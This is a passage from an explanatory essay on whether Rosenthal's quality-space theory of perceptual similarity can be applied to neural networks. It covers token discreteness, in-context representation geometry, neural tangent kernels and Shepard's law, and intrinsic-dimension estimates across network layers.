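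Context can give "monitor" a different activation for each of its meanings, but Robinson and colleagues prove that longer prompts can't remove the irregularities for good. If the set of embedded tokens isn't a smooth surface, then the sets of embedded sequences of any two consecutive lengths can't both be smooth. However, their result is about a surface running through the embeddings, and a language model receives only the separate points.

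### Tokens have no nearer neighbours

Discrete tokens are a serious problem for Rosenthal's construction, because finding a just noticeable difference (JND) requires bringing stimuli physically closer. An experimenter can do this with two image patches by changing pixel values, in steps as small as one of 256 levels in a single pixel, until the model can no longer tell the patches apart. There are no intermediate inputs between the tokens "cat" and "dog", and their numbers in the model's vocabulary are arbitrary labels that don't measure physical distance.

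Rosenthal's criterion for separating the senses shows the difficulty. An experimenter cannot bring two tokens closer together until the network confuses them, just as one cannot do this with a sound and a colour, so by this criterion every token would belong to its own sense.

One way around this is to feed the network mixtures of two embeddings, moving from "cat" to "dog" in small steps and counting the steps that can be discriminated, much as Janiak and colleagues blended the activations for two prompts. But no prompt produces these mixtures, so the chain would include states that no stimulus causes.

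A better way is to vary a graded quantity that the whole prompt conveys. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. An experimenter can change the distribution's mean by small amounts and look for a threshold. If the predictions matched a standard deviation of 100 exactly, a reader who saw one sampled number could tell two means apart with 75 per cent accuracy when they were about 135 apart. With 100 samples, a difference of only 13.5 would give the same accuracy.

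### A state that moves with the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues found that the model's activations formed one curved surface as the mean varied and another as the standard deviation varied. They then gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to the new value. The spread of the predictions widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal, and the activations followed a path from one part of the surface to another.

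Here context moves the state without necessarily changing the map. Two means are harder to tell apart when the predictions are more spread out. With a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100, the means would have to be 270 apart for the reader who sees one sample to distinguish them. On a map whose only dimension is the mean, the context would seem to have shrunk the distances. On a map that also includes the spread, the model has moved to a region where the same difference in means covers fewer JNDs, just as, for the viewer of grey patches, equal differences in luminance cover fewer JNDs at the light end of the scale.

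### Rearranging words within one prompt

Context can also change which words are close to each other. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (not the team that studied the softmax geometry), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, but never showed it the grid. For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. After enough context, the plot at layer 26 looked like the grid.

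In another experiment, the words formed a ring. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were fairly close together, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the match with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. A higher energy means a worse fit. Suppose four words lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1. The energy is 4 if the ring follows the sides, and 6 if it follows two sides and both diagonals. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply.

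The old arrangement doesn't always disappear. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When a prompt contained equal amounts of each, both arrangements were present, in directions at right angles to each other. Each word therefore had a place in both arrangements, and the straight-line distance between two words combined the two.

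### Does the model use the new arrangement?

The rearrangement may be a side effect of how the model solves the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) proposes that the model recalls which words followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Some attention heads (the units that carry out attention) copy information from each word to the next. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation comes to include some of its neighbours' activations.

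A small example shows how this can produce a map. Suppose x, y and z lie in a row on the graph, and their activations have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so every pair is 1.41 apart. If we then add to each activation the average of its neighbours' activations, the distances from x to y and from y to z fall to 0.71, while the distance from x to z stays at 1.41. The word y now lies exactly halfway between x and z, although the model has only mixed neighbouring words. The blog post did the same with 16 random vectors and recovered the whole grid.

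Switching off the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous word destroyed the grid and reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Switching off the 32 heads that most strongly recall what followed earlier occurrences of the current word reduced accuracy to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. The grid alone is therefore not enough for good predictions, but the model may still use it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues did find a causal effect. In prompts based on a ring, they replaced the final activation at a late layer with one from a prompt based on a grid. The model's predictions moved almost all the way to the grid's connections, including some that had never appeared in the ring prompt. They conclude that recall and a representation of the graph work together. But their experiment changed which graph the model followed, and didn't test whether distances between words within a graph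 affect the model's predictions.

Whether the model uses the arrangement for anything else seems to depend on the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a walk through a grid of words, then examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down. The activations reflected the layout, but accuracy reached only about 40 per cent on the four-by-four grid. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

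In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on this kind of task by first showing the model complete worked examples with the words in other positions. A probe could read the layout equally well with or without the examples, but the layout lay in nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. Relative to removing random directions, removing the layout from the activations hurt performance more when the examples were present. The same layout can therefore pass the use test in one prompt and largely fail it in another.

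### One space, or one for each context?

Rosenthal's rule that each space strictly describes one person at one time seems to favour a separate space for each context, although he allows researchers to average over changes in a person's circumstances. But he also wants a quality space to cover everything a person can sense. A grey picture of a banana can produce a yellow quality, which comes from a different place in the space, while grey stays where it was.

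On the second view, "bank" beside a river and "bank" beside money are different stimuli at different places in one large space, whose points are whole prompts instead of words. This view fits a network more easily than a person, because a network's weights don't change between prompts. But it means "apple" and "orange" don't have a single distance between them.

If we want distances between the words themselves, we have to combine contexts. Suppose the toy network receives one of two questions. The first makes it answer from h1, as before, and the second makes it answer "yes" with probability sigmoid(2h2 − 2). Using the local lengths from the output-sensitivity metric, the possible distances are:

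| Context | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second question | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The average of the two distances depends on how often each question appears. The larger distance is closer to a measure of the network's capacity to tell the inputs apart, because it is zero only when neither question lets the network do so. The largest of several distances also still obeys the rules for a distance.

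For text, this method fails once we allow enough contexts. If the prompt tells a capable model to repeat the word it has just read, any two words produce completely different outputs, at the maximum Fisher–Rao distance of 3.14. The largest distance over all prompts is then the same for every pair of words, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as from "democracy". These distances pass the zero-distance test but don't rank any pair of words as more similar than another.

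This problem is less severe for image patches. Asking a vision model to reproduce a shade exactly won't make two barely different shades maximally distinct unless the model can reproduce them perfectly. The model still has discrimination thresholds in the most favourable context, so a single space of what it can discriminate across contexts is a reasonable goal and fits Rosenthal's idea of a full repertoire.

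For words, one space per context seems better than a single fixed one, and such spaces can be fairly stable. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes how activations of the same word gather into tight clusters as a random walk continues. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that, late in a long context, the current token and the task together explain most of the variation in activations. A researcher could fix a task, let the context settle, and measure how differently the model responds to each word. The distances would hold for that task, but another task could order the same words differently.

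## Can similarity be read from how learning spreads between inputs?

An animal that learns something about one stimulus usually applies it to similar ones. In 1956, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch lit at a single wavelength, such as 550 nanometres, and then tested them with other wavelengths. The birds pecked less the farther the wavelength was from the trained one. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient. It suggests another candidate for a network's quality space, in which two inputs are close if what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

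### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that these gradients follow a universal law. As Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, explains, an experimenter records how often a response learned to one stimulus occurs to another, for every pair in a set. Multidimensional scaling then places the stimuli in a psychological space so that stronger generalisation means a shorter distance. In that space, the strength of generalisation falls off exponentially:

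g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the stimuli and k sets how fast generalisation fades. If g falls to a half at a distance of 1, it is a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3. The pigeons' data fit this curve well, and so did human similarity data for hues. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports the same shape for bees judging their distance and direction from a landmark.

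In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan explain why the law should hold. Suppose a bird finds that a berry is edible. Other berries of the same kind are edible too, and the kind occupies some region of the psychological space, but the bird doesn't know the region's size or location. Along one dimension, a region of length s that contains the first berry also contains a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. For example, the region contains a berry at distance 1 with probability 1/2 if its length is 2, and 3/4 if its length is 4.

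The bird therefore has to average over all possible lengths. If it knows nothing about them except their average, the least committed assumption is that the probability of a length is proportional to e^(−ks). Longer regions are more likely to contain the first berry, which multiplies this by s. The average is then

g(d) = ∫ k² s e^(−ks) (1 − d/s) ds, from s = d to infinity, = e^(−kd)

Other reasonable assumptions about the lengths give curves that are nearly exponential. But Nosofsky (1988) found a Gaussian curve, which is flatter close to the training stimulus, in experiments on identifying and categorising stimuli.

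### Generalising without confusing

On this account, generalisation is "not a failure of discrimination", as Shepard puts it. Someone who has eaten a red apple expects a green one to be edible, though they can tell the two apart. A generalisation gradient can therefore be wide even where discrimination is fine-grained.

Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, interprets the law differently, treating the strength of generalisation as essentially the probability of confusion. Sims takes the mistakes people made in experiments where they had to identify each stimulus, and converts them into similarities with the formula used earlier for loudness and taste. Sims shows that any system with limited capacity will have an exponential gradient if it keeps the loss from its errors as low as possible. The image compression method JPEG also has one,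 measured by how often it replaces one pixel value with another.

Rosenthal could accept a gradient made from identification errors, because the errors show what people fail to discriminate. The pigeons' gradient is harder to use, since a bird that pecks at 560 nanometres might be unable to tell it from 550, or might see the difference and treat it as unimportant. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* takes a steeper gradient as a sign of finer discrimination, but a dog that could distinguish two odours would still have a flat gradient if it gave the alert for both.

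### The neural tangent kernel

In a neural network, we can calculate exactly how learning spreads. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast that output changes with each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

One step of ordinary training on x changes the weights by

Δw = −η L′ ∇f(x)

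where η is the learning rate and L′ is the slope of the error as f(x) changes. For a small step, the output at another input x′ changes by

Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δw = −η L′ K(x, x′)

The factor −ηL′ is the same for every x′, so a step on x changes the output at each x′ in proportion to K(x, x′). A step that raises f(x) by 1 raises f(x′) by K(x, x′) / K(x, x).

Shepard and Kannappan's simple network had 20 inputs representing stimuli along a scale, such as tones of increasing pitch. Each hidden unit responded to a range of neighbouring stimuli, and units with wider ranges responded more weakly. Training changed only the weights from these units to a response. Training on one stimulus affected the response to another through the hidden units that responded to both, and the response fell off exponentially with distance from the trained stimulus.

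The toy network computes the score 4h1 + 0 × h2 − 4. If we train only its two output weights and its constant (the bias), the gradient of the score is (h1, h2, 1), and

K(x, x′) = h1 h1′ + h2 h2′ + 1

For a training step on A, the formula gives 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 3.8 for C. If the step raises A's score by 0.30, it raises B's by 0.35 and C's by 0.38. The formula is exact here because the score is linear in the weights we are training.

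Both B and C move further than A, the input that the network trained on. K therefore can't be a measure of closeness, because nothing is closer to A than A itself. Similarly, in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned to approach a panel of one length responded more strongly to a panel twice as long. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) correct K for this effect by taking the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 for A with itself, 0.980 for A and B, and 0.958 for A and C.

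### The same answers, but different learning

Multiplying h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, the rescaling that changed A's nearest neighbour in raw distance, leaves every answer the same. But a step on A now changes the scores of A, B and C in the ratio 102 : 152 : 102.8, so a step that raises A's score by 0.30 raises B's by 0.45 and C's by 0.30. Rescaling also changed how far a new fact about pines spread to oaks and roses.

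The spread of learning also depends on which weights the training changes:

| What the step on A changes | K for A | K for B | K for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The weight on h1 only | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both weights and the bias | 3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Both weights and the bias, after multiplying h1 by 10 | 102 | 152 | 102.8 |

The network treats A and C alike and B differently, and only the second row matches this. The choice of which weights to train matters in practice because people often adapt a large model by training only a small set of added weights.

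The cosine still depends on the coordinates. If we divide h2 by 10, which changes no output, the cosine is 0.981 for A and B but 0.998 for A and C, so C becomes the nearest neighbour. Charpiat and colleagues point out that natural gradients would remove this dependence. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the outputs over some set of inputs, instead of how much it changes the weights. But with A, B and C as the set, the toy network has three inputs and three trainable numbers, so it can adjust each score separately. A natural-gradient step on A would leave the scores of B and C unchanged, and every pair would be equally dissimilar, as happened when we whitened the activations with too few inputs. Most networks also don't learn by natural gradients.

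### What experiments on trained networks found

Charpiat and colleagues wanted to explain why a network can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. They had trained networks to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using badly aligned maps as training data. The median error on carefully aligned test images fell from 18 pixels for the original maps to 3.5 after the networks corrected them. They proposed that what a network learns from one image carries over to similar images, so random errors in the labels cancel out. From the measured similarities, they estimated that this effect cut the noise to about 2 per cent, as much as averaging 2,500 independent labels would.

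The neighbours this measure found were mostly plausible. The images nearest to a suburban one had similar houses and vegetation, although people would not see some of them, such as those with large buildings, as similar. In another test, small networks learned to predict a wave, and the number of neighbours each input had was inversely proportional to the wave's frequency. This is some evidence that learning spreads less widely when a task requires finer distinctions.

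They also proved that in networks with a single output and an ordinary final layer, two inputs with the same gradient always have the same output. For the zero-distance test, this means that the length of the difference between two gradients is never zero for inputs that the network discriminates by that output. But inputs with the same output can have different gradients. In the toy network with trainable output weights, the length of the gradient difference is 0.5 for A and B and 0.8 for A and C, exactly the raw Euclidean distances.

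Training the earlier weights too doesn't solve this. Charpiat and colleagues show that each activation then contributes to K according to how strongly the neurons that receive it affect the output. The output neuron receives h2, so h2 contributes even though its current weight is zero.

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call a network locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for nearby inputs and gradually less for those further away. On two artificial datasets of points in curved or box-like shapes, the correlation between distance along the shape and relative change in prediction was −0.97 and −0.92 for ReLU networks, compared with −0.48 and −0.14 for networks of the same size without nonlinear operations.

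Their formulas for a network with one hidden layer explain the difference. In the linear version, a step that changes the output for x by 1 changes it for x′ by

(x · x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

When each input is a single number, a training step on x = 1 changes the output for x′ = 10 by 5.5 times as much as the output for x. A ReLU network multiplies this ratio by the fraction of the neurons active for x that are also active for x′. Distant inputs tend to share fewer active neurons, so their outputs change less.

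He and Su also used the spread of learning to sort images without labels. They trained a network to separate a mixture of two digits, such as 5 and 9, from other digits. An algorithm then grouped the images in the mixture by how much a training step on each one changed the network's output for the others. For six pairs that are hard to separate, one version using a convolutional network grouped 64 to 98 per cent of images correctly, compared with 50 to 77 per cent for a standard method applied directly to the images. On photographs of animals and vehicles, no version exceeded 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50. These scores measure agreement with human categories, which a network's quality space need not follow.

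Researchers have also found Shepard's curve in vision networks by comparing activations instead of training the networks. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on people's similarity judgements of natural images. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland) then replaced the psychological distances with distances between activations in 24 vision models. Human similarity ratings again fell steeply at first and then levelled off as distance increased. Gaussian curves fitted best, with an R² of 0.85, against 0.82 for exponential curves and 0.68 for straight lines. These figures come from averages over bins of image pairs, which hide much of the variation between individual pairs. The models also put very similar pictures, such as two giraffes, further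 apart than people's ratings implied.

A shorter study, *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (Carstensen, Frankland and Favila, 2025), examined every layer of one network, VGG11, and found the curve reliably only in the last four hidden layers. Both studies show how human judgements vary with a network's distances, but not whether something the network itself learns about one giraffe would spread to the other in the same way.

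### The kernel changes as the network learns

In theory, a network can keep the same kernel throughout training. According to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), this requires infinitely wide hidden layers, special scaling factors, infinitely small steps, and weights that hardly move from their starting values. Even in very wide networks, the kernel may not stay the same. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) explains that the kernel settles to a fixed one in regression, where a network predicts quantities, but argues that it diverges when a network learns to classify.

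Experiments suggest that the way learning spreads between inputs does change in networks of ordinary size. He and Su's grouping method worked better when it started from trained weights than from random ones, so training had made the spread of learning more informative. Charpiat and colleagues trained a new network in each of three rounds, with better-aligned maps each time, and the pattern of neighbours differed from round to round. By the third round, an image tended to have fewer close neighbours, which they suggest may reflect finer distinctions.

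Shepard and Kannappan observed a similar effect when they let training change the hidden units as well as the response weights. The network learned ten responses in turn, each only to the same five neighbouring stimuli. It then learned a new response to one of the five. The new response spread to the other four but dropped more sharply at the edges of the group than a response did before this training. Learning had stretched the space at the boundary, much as classification makes a network more sensitive where categories meet.

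A quality space may need only a stable similarity ranking, even if the kernel changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which interprets the kernel as a "model-specific similarity measurement", assumes only that the ranking of inputs by how much they influence one another stays fairly stable during training. That ranking would be enough to say which inputs are nearest.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the kernels of two large language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while training a small set of added weights on financial sentiment analysis. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the gradients for different types of logical inference. If the gradients for two types are at right angles, a small training step on one should not affect the other. The types would then be separate for learning,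 but the model could still confuse them in its answers or distinguish two inputs of the same type.

### Is an unused way of learning part of the space?

When two inputs have a high K, a small training step has difficulty separating them, because moving the output for one also moves the output for the other. Charpiat and colleagues describe such inputs as ones the network can't distinguish, but the network may already discriminate them. A and B have a cosine of 0.980, higher than that of A and C, yet the network discriminates A from B and gives A and C the same answer.

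Learning can also end that equality. After the step that raised A's score by 0.30, the probability of "yes" is 0.574 for A and 0.594 for C, so a reader with enough samples can tell them apart. The step gave h2 a weight it didn't have before. The similarity measured by K therefore describes a change into a slightly different network, which may have a different quality space.

Most language models also have fixed weights while people use them. We can still compute a frozen network's gradients, but they don't change its weights. We could call K a disposition, a way the network would respond to training if training happened. Discriminations are dispositions too, because a network would still distinguish two shades that nobody has shown it. But showing it the shades leaves its weights unchanged, whereas a training step changes them in a way that depends on a learning rule that isn't part of the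 frozen network. Discrimination doesn't require the ability to learn, since a person who could no longer form new habits could still tell red from orange.

A quality space can help explain learning as well as discrimination. W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that learning depends on one. A creature rewarded for responding to a red circle responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If it found all stimuli equally alike, no reward could teach it a habit, because nothing would determine which later stimuli the lesson applied to. Quine therefore thought that some spacing of qualities must be innate. Smith and Heise call this "animal" similarity and contrast it with the conceptual similarity behind broader categories.

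If the space is meant to explain generalisation, K is a serious candidate, and discriminations alone may not be enough. Shepard's approach is a compromise in which one set of distances explains both discrimination and generalisation, with generalisation falling off as distance grows. But if discriminations fix those distances, the toy network does not fit this approach. A and C are at zero distance, so anything the network learns about A should apply equally to C, yet C's score moves 1.27 times as far as A's. Weight decay would gradually remove h2 and with it most of this mismatch, so a well-trained network might fit Shepard's approach better.

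### Generalising from an example in the prompt

A language model with frozen weights can still learn, in a limited sense, from examples in its prompt. An experimenter could show a vision-language model one colour patch, call it a "dax", and ask whether other patches are daxes. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 for three patches increasingly unlike the first, Shepard's law implies that their distances from the first patch increase in equal steps, because each probability is half the one before.

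This method has three advantages over K. The weights stay the same, the model does similar tasks in ordinary use, and redescribing its layers can't change the result, because the experimenter reads only its answers. But converting probabilities into distances in this way assumes the exponential law, so the same data can't test that law. Like similarity ratings, the results may also reflect what the model has learned about how people extend names.

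It is also better to give the model only one example. *Is Generalization General?* notes that Shepard's theory covers learning from a single stimulus, and that contrasting examples can produce gradients of other shapes. In experiments by Livesey and McLaren (2009), people learned to respond differently to two stimuli. At first their responses peaked at a stimulus beyond the training one, but later they increased steadily along the whole scale. Livesey and McLaren attribute the change to people finding a rule they could put into words. A language model given a dax and a non-dax might similarly adopt the rule "the bluer, the more likely to be a dax" and give its strongest "yes" to a patch far from the original.

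The experimenter should also run an odd-one-out task on the same patches. Suppose the model accepts ten shades of blue as daxes with equal confidence but reliably picks the odd one out among any of them. Distances based on the "dax" answers would put all ten shades at the same point, so the zero-distance test would rule out those distances as the model's quality space.

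## How many dimensions does the space have?

In multidimensional scaling, which Shepard used to turn generalisation into distances, the researcher chooses how many dimensions the map will have. In Rosenthal's construction, the discriminations determine the number. If every grey patch has one neighbour a JND lighter and another a JND darker, all the patches fit on a line. If a slightly bluish patch is also one JND from a grey, and no chain of lighter or darker greys leads to it, the map needs a second dimension. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, describe dimensions as emerging in this way.

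For networks, researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate points on the surface the activations occupy. A spiral drawn on a page has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the spiral is enough to locate any point on it.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The most common method for estimating the number of dimensions comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

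If a ball centred on a point just reaches the point's second-nearest neighbour, the nearest neighbour lies inside it. If the points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d, so the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the nearest is μ^−d. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a plane the fraction is a quarter, and in ten dimensions it is about one in a thousand.

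To apply the method, we measure the distance between every pair of points, find the two shortest distances r₁ and r₂ from each point, calculate μ = r₂/r₁, and look for the d that best fits the ratios. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms. Maximising the likelihood instead gives a short formula for N points:

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

Suppose a layer with two numbers produces these six activations:

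| Activation | Nearest (r₁) | Second nearest (r₂) | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.41 | 5.66 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4.24 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| (4, 4) | 2.83 | 4.24 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| (6, 6) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| (7, 7) | 1.41 | 4.24 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| (12, 12) | 7.07 | 8.49 | 1.2 | 0.18 |

The logarithms add up to about 4.9, so d is about 1.2. The true dimension is 1, because the activations lie on a line, but six points are too few for a closer estimate. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube.

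*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) gives log 2 / log μ as a shortcut for estimating the dimension d from a single ratio μ, the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. A ratio of 1.41 implies 2 dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 implies about 10. In high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so small errors in the ratio become large errors in d.

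### Width and principal components

A layer's width is the number of values it computes for each input. The number of principal components is the number of straight directions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance. Both can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, the loop that the weekdays form in Llama's activations has one intrinsic dimension, but a flat loop takes two principal components, and each activation vector has 4,096 values.

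The gap is wide in real networks. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. The layer has 4,096 units, and about 200 principal components cover 90 per cent of the variance, but the two-neighbour estimate is about 18. For an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations, the estimate was about a hundred times larger. They concluded that the real activations lie on a strongly curved surface.

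Some recent work uses the same term for a count of principal components. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted the components needed to reconstruct activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in 58 language models. The middle third of the layers needed more components than the outer thirds in 76 per cent of the models. In an untrained model, the count was about 91 per cent of the width. These are linear counts, so they can't be compared with two-neighbour estimates. The effective rank of G instead counts the directions to which the output is sensitive at one activation.

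### The rise and fall across layers

In image classifiers, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. Later studies of transformers found a similar rise and fall, with lower peaks:

| Networks | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Ansuini and colleagues) | 100 to 120 for most designs | 12 to 25 at the last hidden layer |
| Protein transformers (Valeriani and colleagues) | 20 to 32 | 5 to 7 for much of the network, then a rise |
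| Image transformers (Valeriani and colleagues) | 25 to 32 | About 22, then a shallow second peak in the larger models |
| Six language models (Mabrok) | 19 to 22 | Falls towards the output |

The classifiers with the lowest dimension at the last hidden layer made the fewest errors on new images (a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error). Mabrok found nearly the same peak in models with widths from 768 to 2,048.

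Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the number of dimensions that representations occupy in five language models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The estimates were in the tens, and in four of the models they were high from about layer 6 or 7 until about layer 20. This peak mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text. Inputs that were close neighbours at the peak were usually not neighbours at the first layer, and probes for syntax and meaning began to work well at about the depth of the peak.

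The estimated number of dimensions also depends on the text. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest estimates for 100-word passages, followed by 18-word sentences and then sentences of 8 to 13 words. Nesting one clause inside another, by changing "and" to "that" in sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", also raised the estimate in the later layers.

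Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise cannot be real. Almost every component of a network can stretch distances by only a limited factor, and no function of that kind can turn a curve into a surface. Intrinsic dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, much as discrimination classes can merge but never split. For language models the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite set of prompts gives only separate points. They found that the estimates closely track how evenly variance is spread across directions.

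Their proof treats each layer as a function of the whole layer before it. Studies of language models usually record only the last position, which also depends on earlier positions through attention, so the proof doesn't rule out a rise there. The proof does apply to the image classifiers, where the rise was largest.

An estimate can also rise because a layer enlarges variation that was already there. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 other directions to points on a plane. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points and increased with many more, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter. A layer that magnified the noise would have the same effect without adding a dimension. The estimate therefore describes how activations spread at the distance between neighbours.

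### Three dimensions for colour, and how many for smell?

People can match any colour by mixing three primary lights, but not by mixing two. Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, traces this result to the 17th century. It fits Rosenthal's approach, because it rests on which lights people can't tell apart. Each wavelength in a light can have its own intensity, so lights can vary in unlimited ways, but human vision reduces them to three numbers. The eye's three types of colour receptor explain this, but in general the number of receptor types doesn't determine the number of dimensions. Young and colleagues point out that several types contribute to the sense of temperature, which seems to have a single dimension from cold to hot.

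Humans have about 400 types of smell receptor. When Young and colleagues wrote, nobody had built an odour space from JNDs, so they estimated how many dimensions it would have by assuming that a mixture smells intermediate between its components. Two molecules and their mixtures then fill a line, four fill a square and eight fill a cube. Each doubling of the number of molecules adds one dimension, so 1,000 molecules need about 10 dimensions and 100,000 need 17.

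This calculation conflicts with their report that nobody had found two different mixtures that people couldn't distinguish. If four molecules sit at the corners of a square, an equal mixture of one diagonal pair falls at the centre, and so does an equal mixture of the other pair, so the two mixtures should smell the same. If every mixture did smell different, four molecules would need three dimensions and 1,000 would need 999.

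Direct measurement hasn't settled the number. In 2014, Bushdid and colleagues claimed that people can discriminate at least a trillion odours, after testing 260 pairs of mixtures. Meister applied their method to an imaginary microbe that has only three responses to smells and also got about a trillion. He then reproduced the human results with a model that places every odour on a one-dimensional ring, where only 10 odours can be distinguished. Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, showed that the method could give almost any answer from the same data.

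Studies of how people describe and compare smells give lower figures. Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues (2024), in *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space*, report that a curved surface of fewer than 10 dimensions accounts for over 80 per cent of the variance in human perceptual data. Descriptions are weaker evidence for a space defined by discrimination, since people can call two smells "fruity" and still easily tell them apart. *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, which derived dimensions from ratings of 144 odours, recommends checking those dimensions with discrimination tests.

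For objects, the number is in the dozens. In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues fitted a model to about 1.5 million choices of the odd one out among photographs of 1,854 objects. The model represented each object as a list of numbers and was penalised for using many dimensions. They reported 49 dimensions, and the number rose to 66 with 4.7 million choices. The photographs were easy to tell apart, so the choices measured judged similarity, which Rosenthal doesn't accept as a foundation for a quality space.

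### Why 20 in a layer and 3 for colour don't compare

An estimate of 20 dimensions for a middle layer doesn't mean that the network's space is richer than human colour space, which has three. Colour is only one kind of quality, while the layer's estimate comes from photographs or sentences that differ in subject, style, shape and much else. A person looking at the same photographs would also have experiences that vary in far more than three ways.

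The choice of inputs can reverse a result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared prompts ending in nouns with prompts ending in prepositions. Nouns had the higher dimension when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions had the higher dimension when it contained 25 words of each kind, with 400 prompts per word.

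They traced this to scale. Their estimator generalises the two-neighbour method by comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. With 400 prompts per word, all 128 neighbours can end in the same word, so the estimate reflects how that word's activation varies with context. With four prompts per word, nearly all the neighbours end in other words, so the estimate reflects differences between words. For 10,000 prompts and 128 neighbours, the shift from the first kind of estimate to the second begins at about 78 different words.

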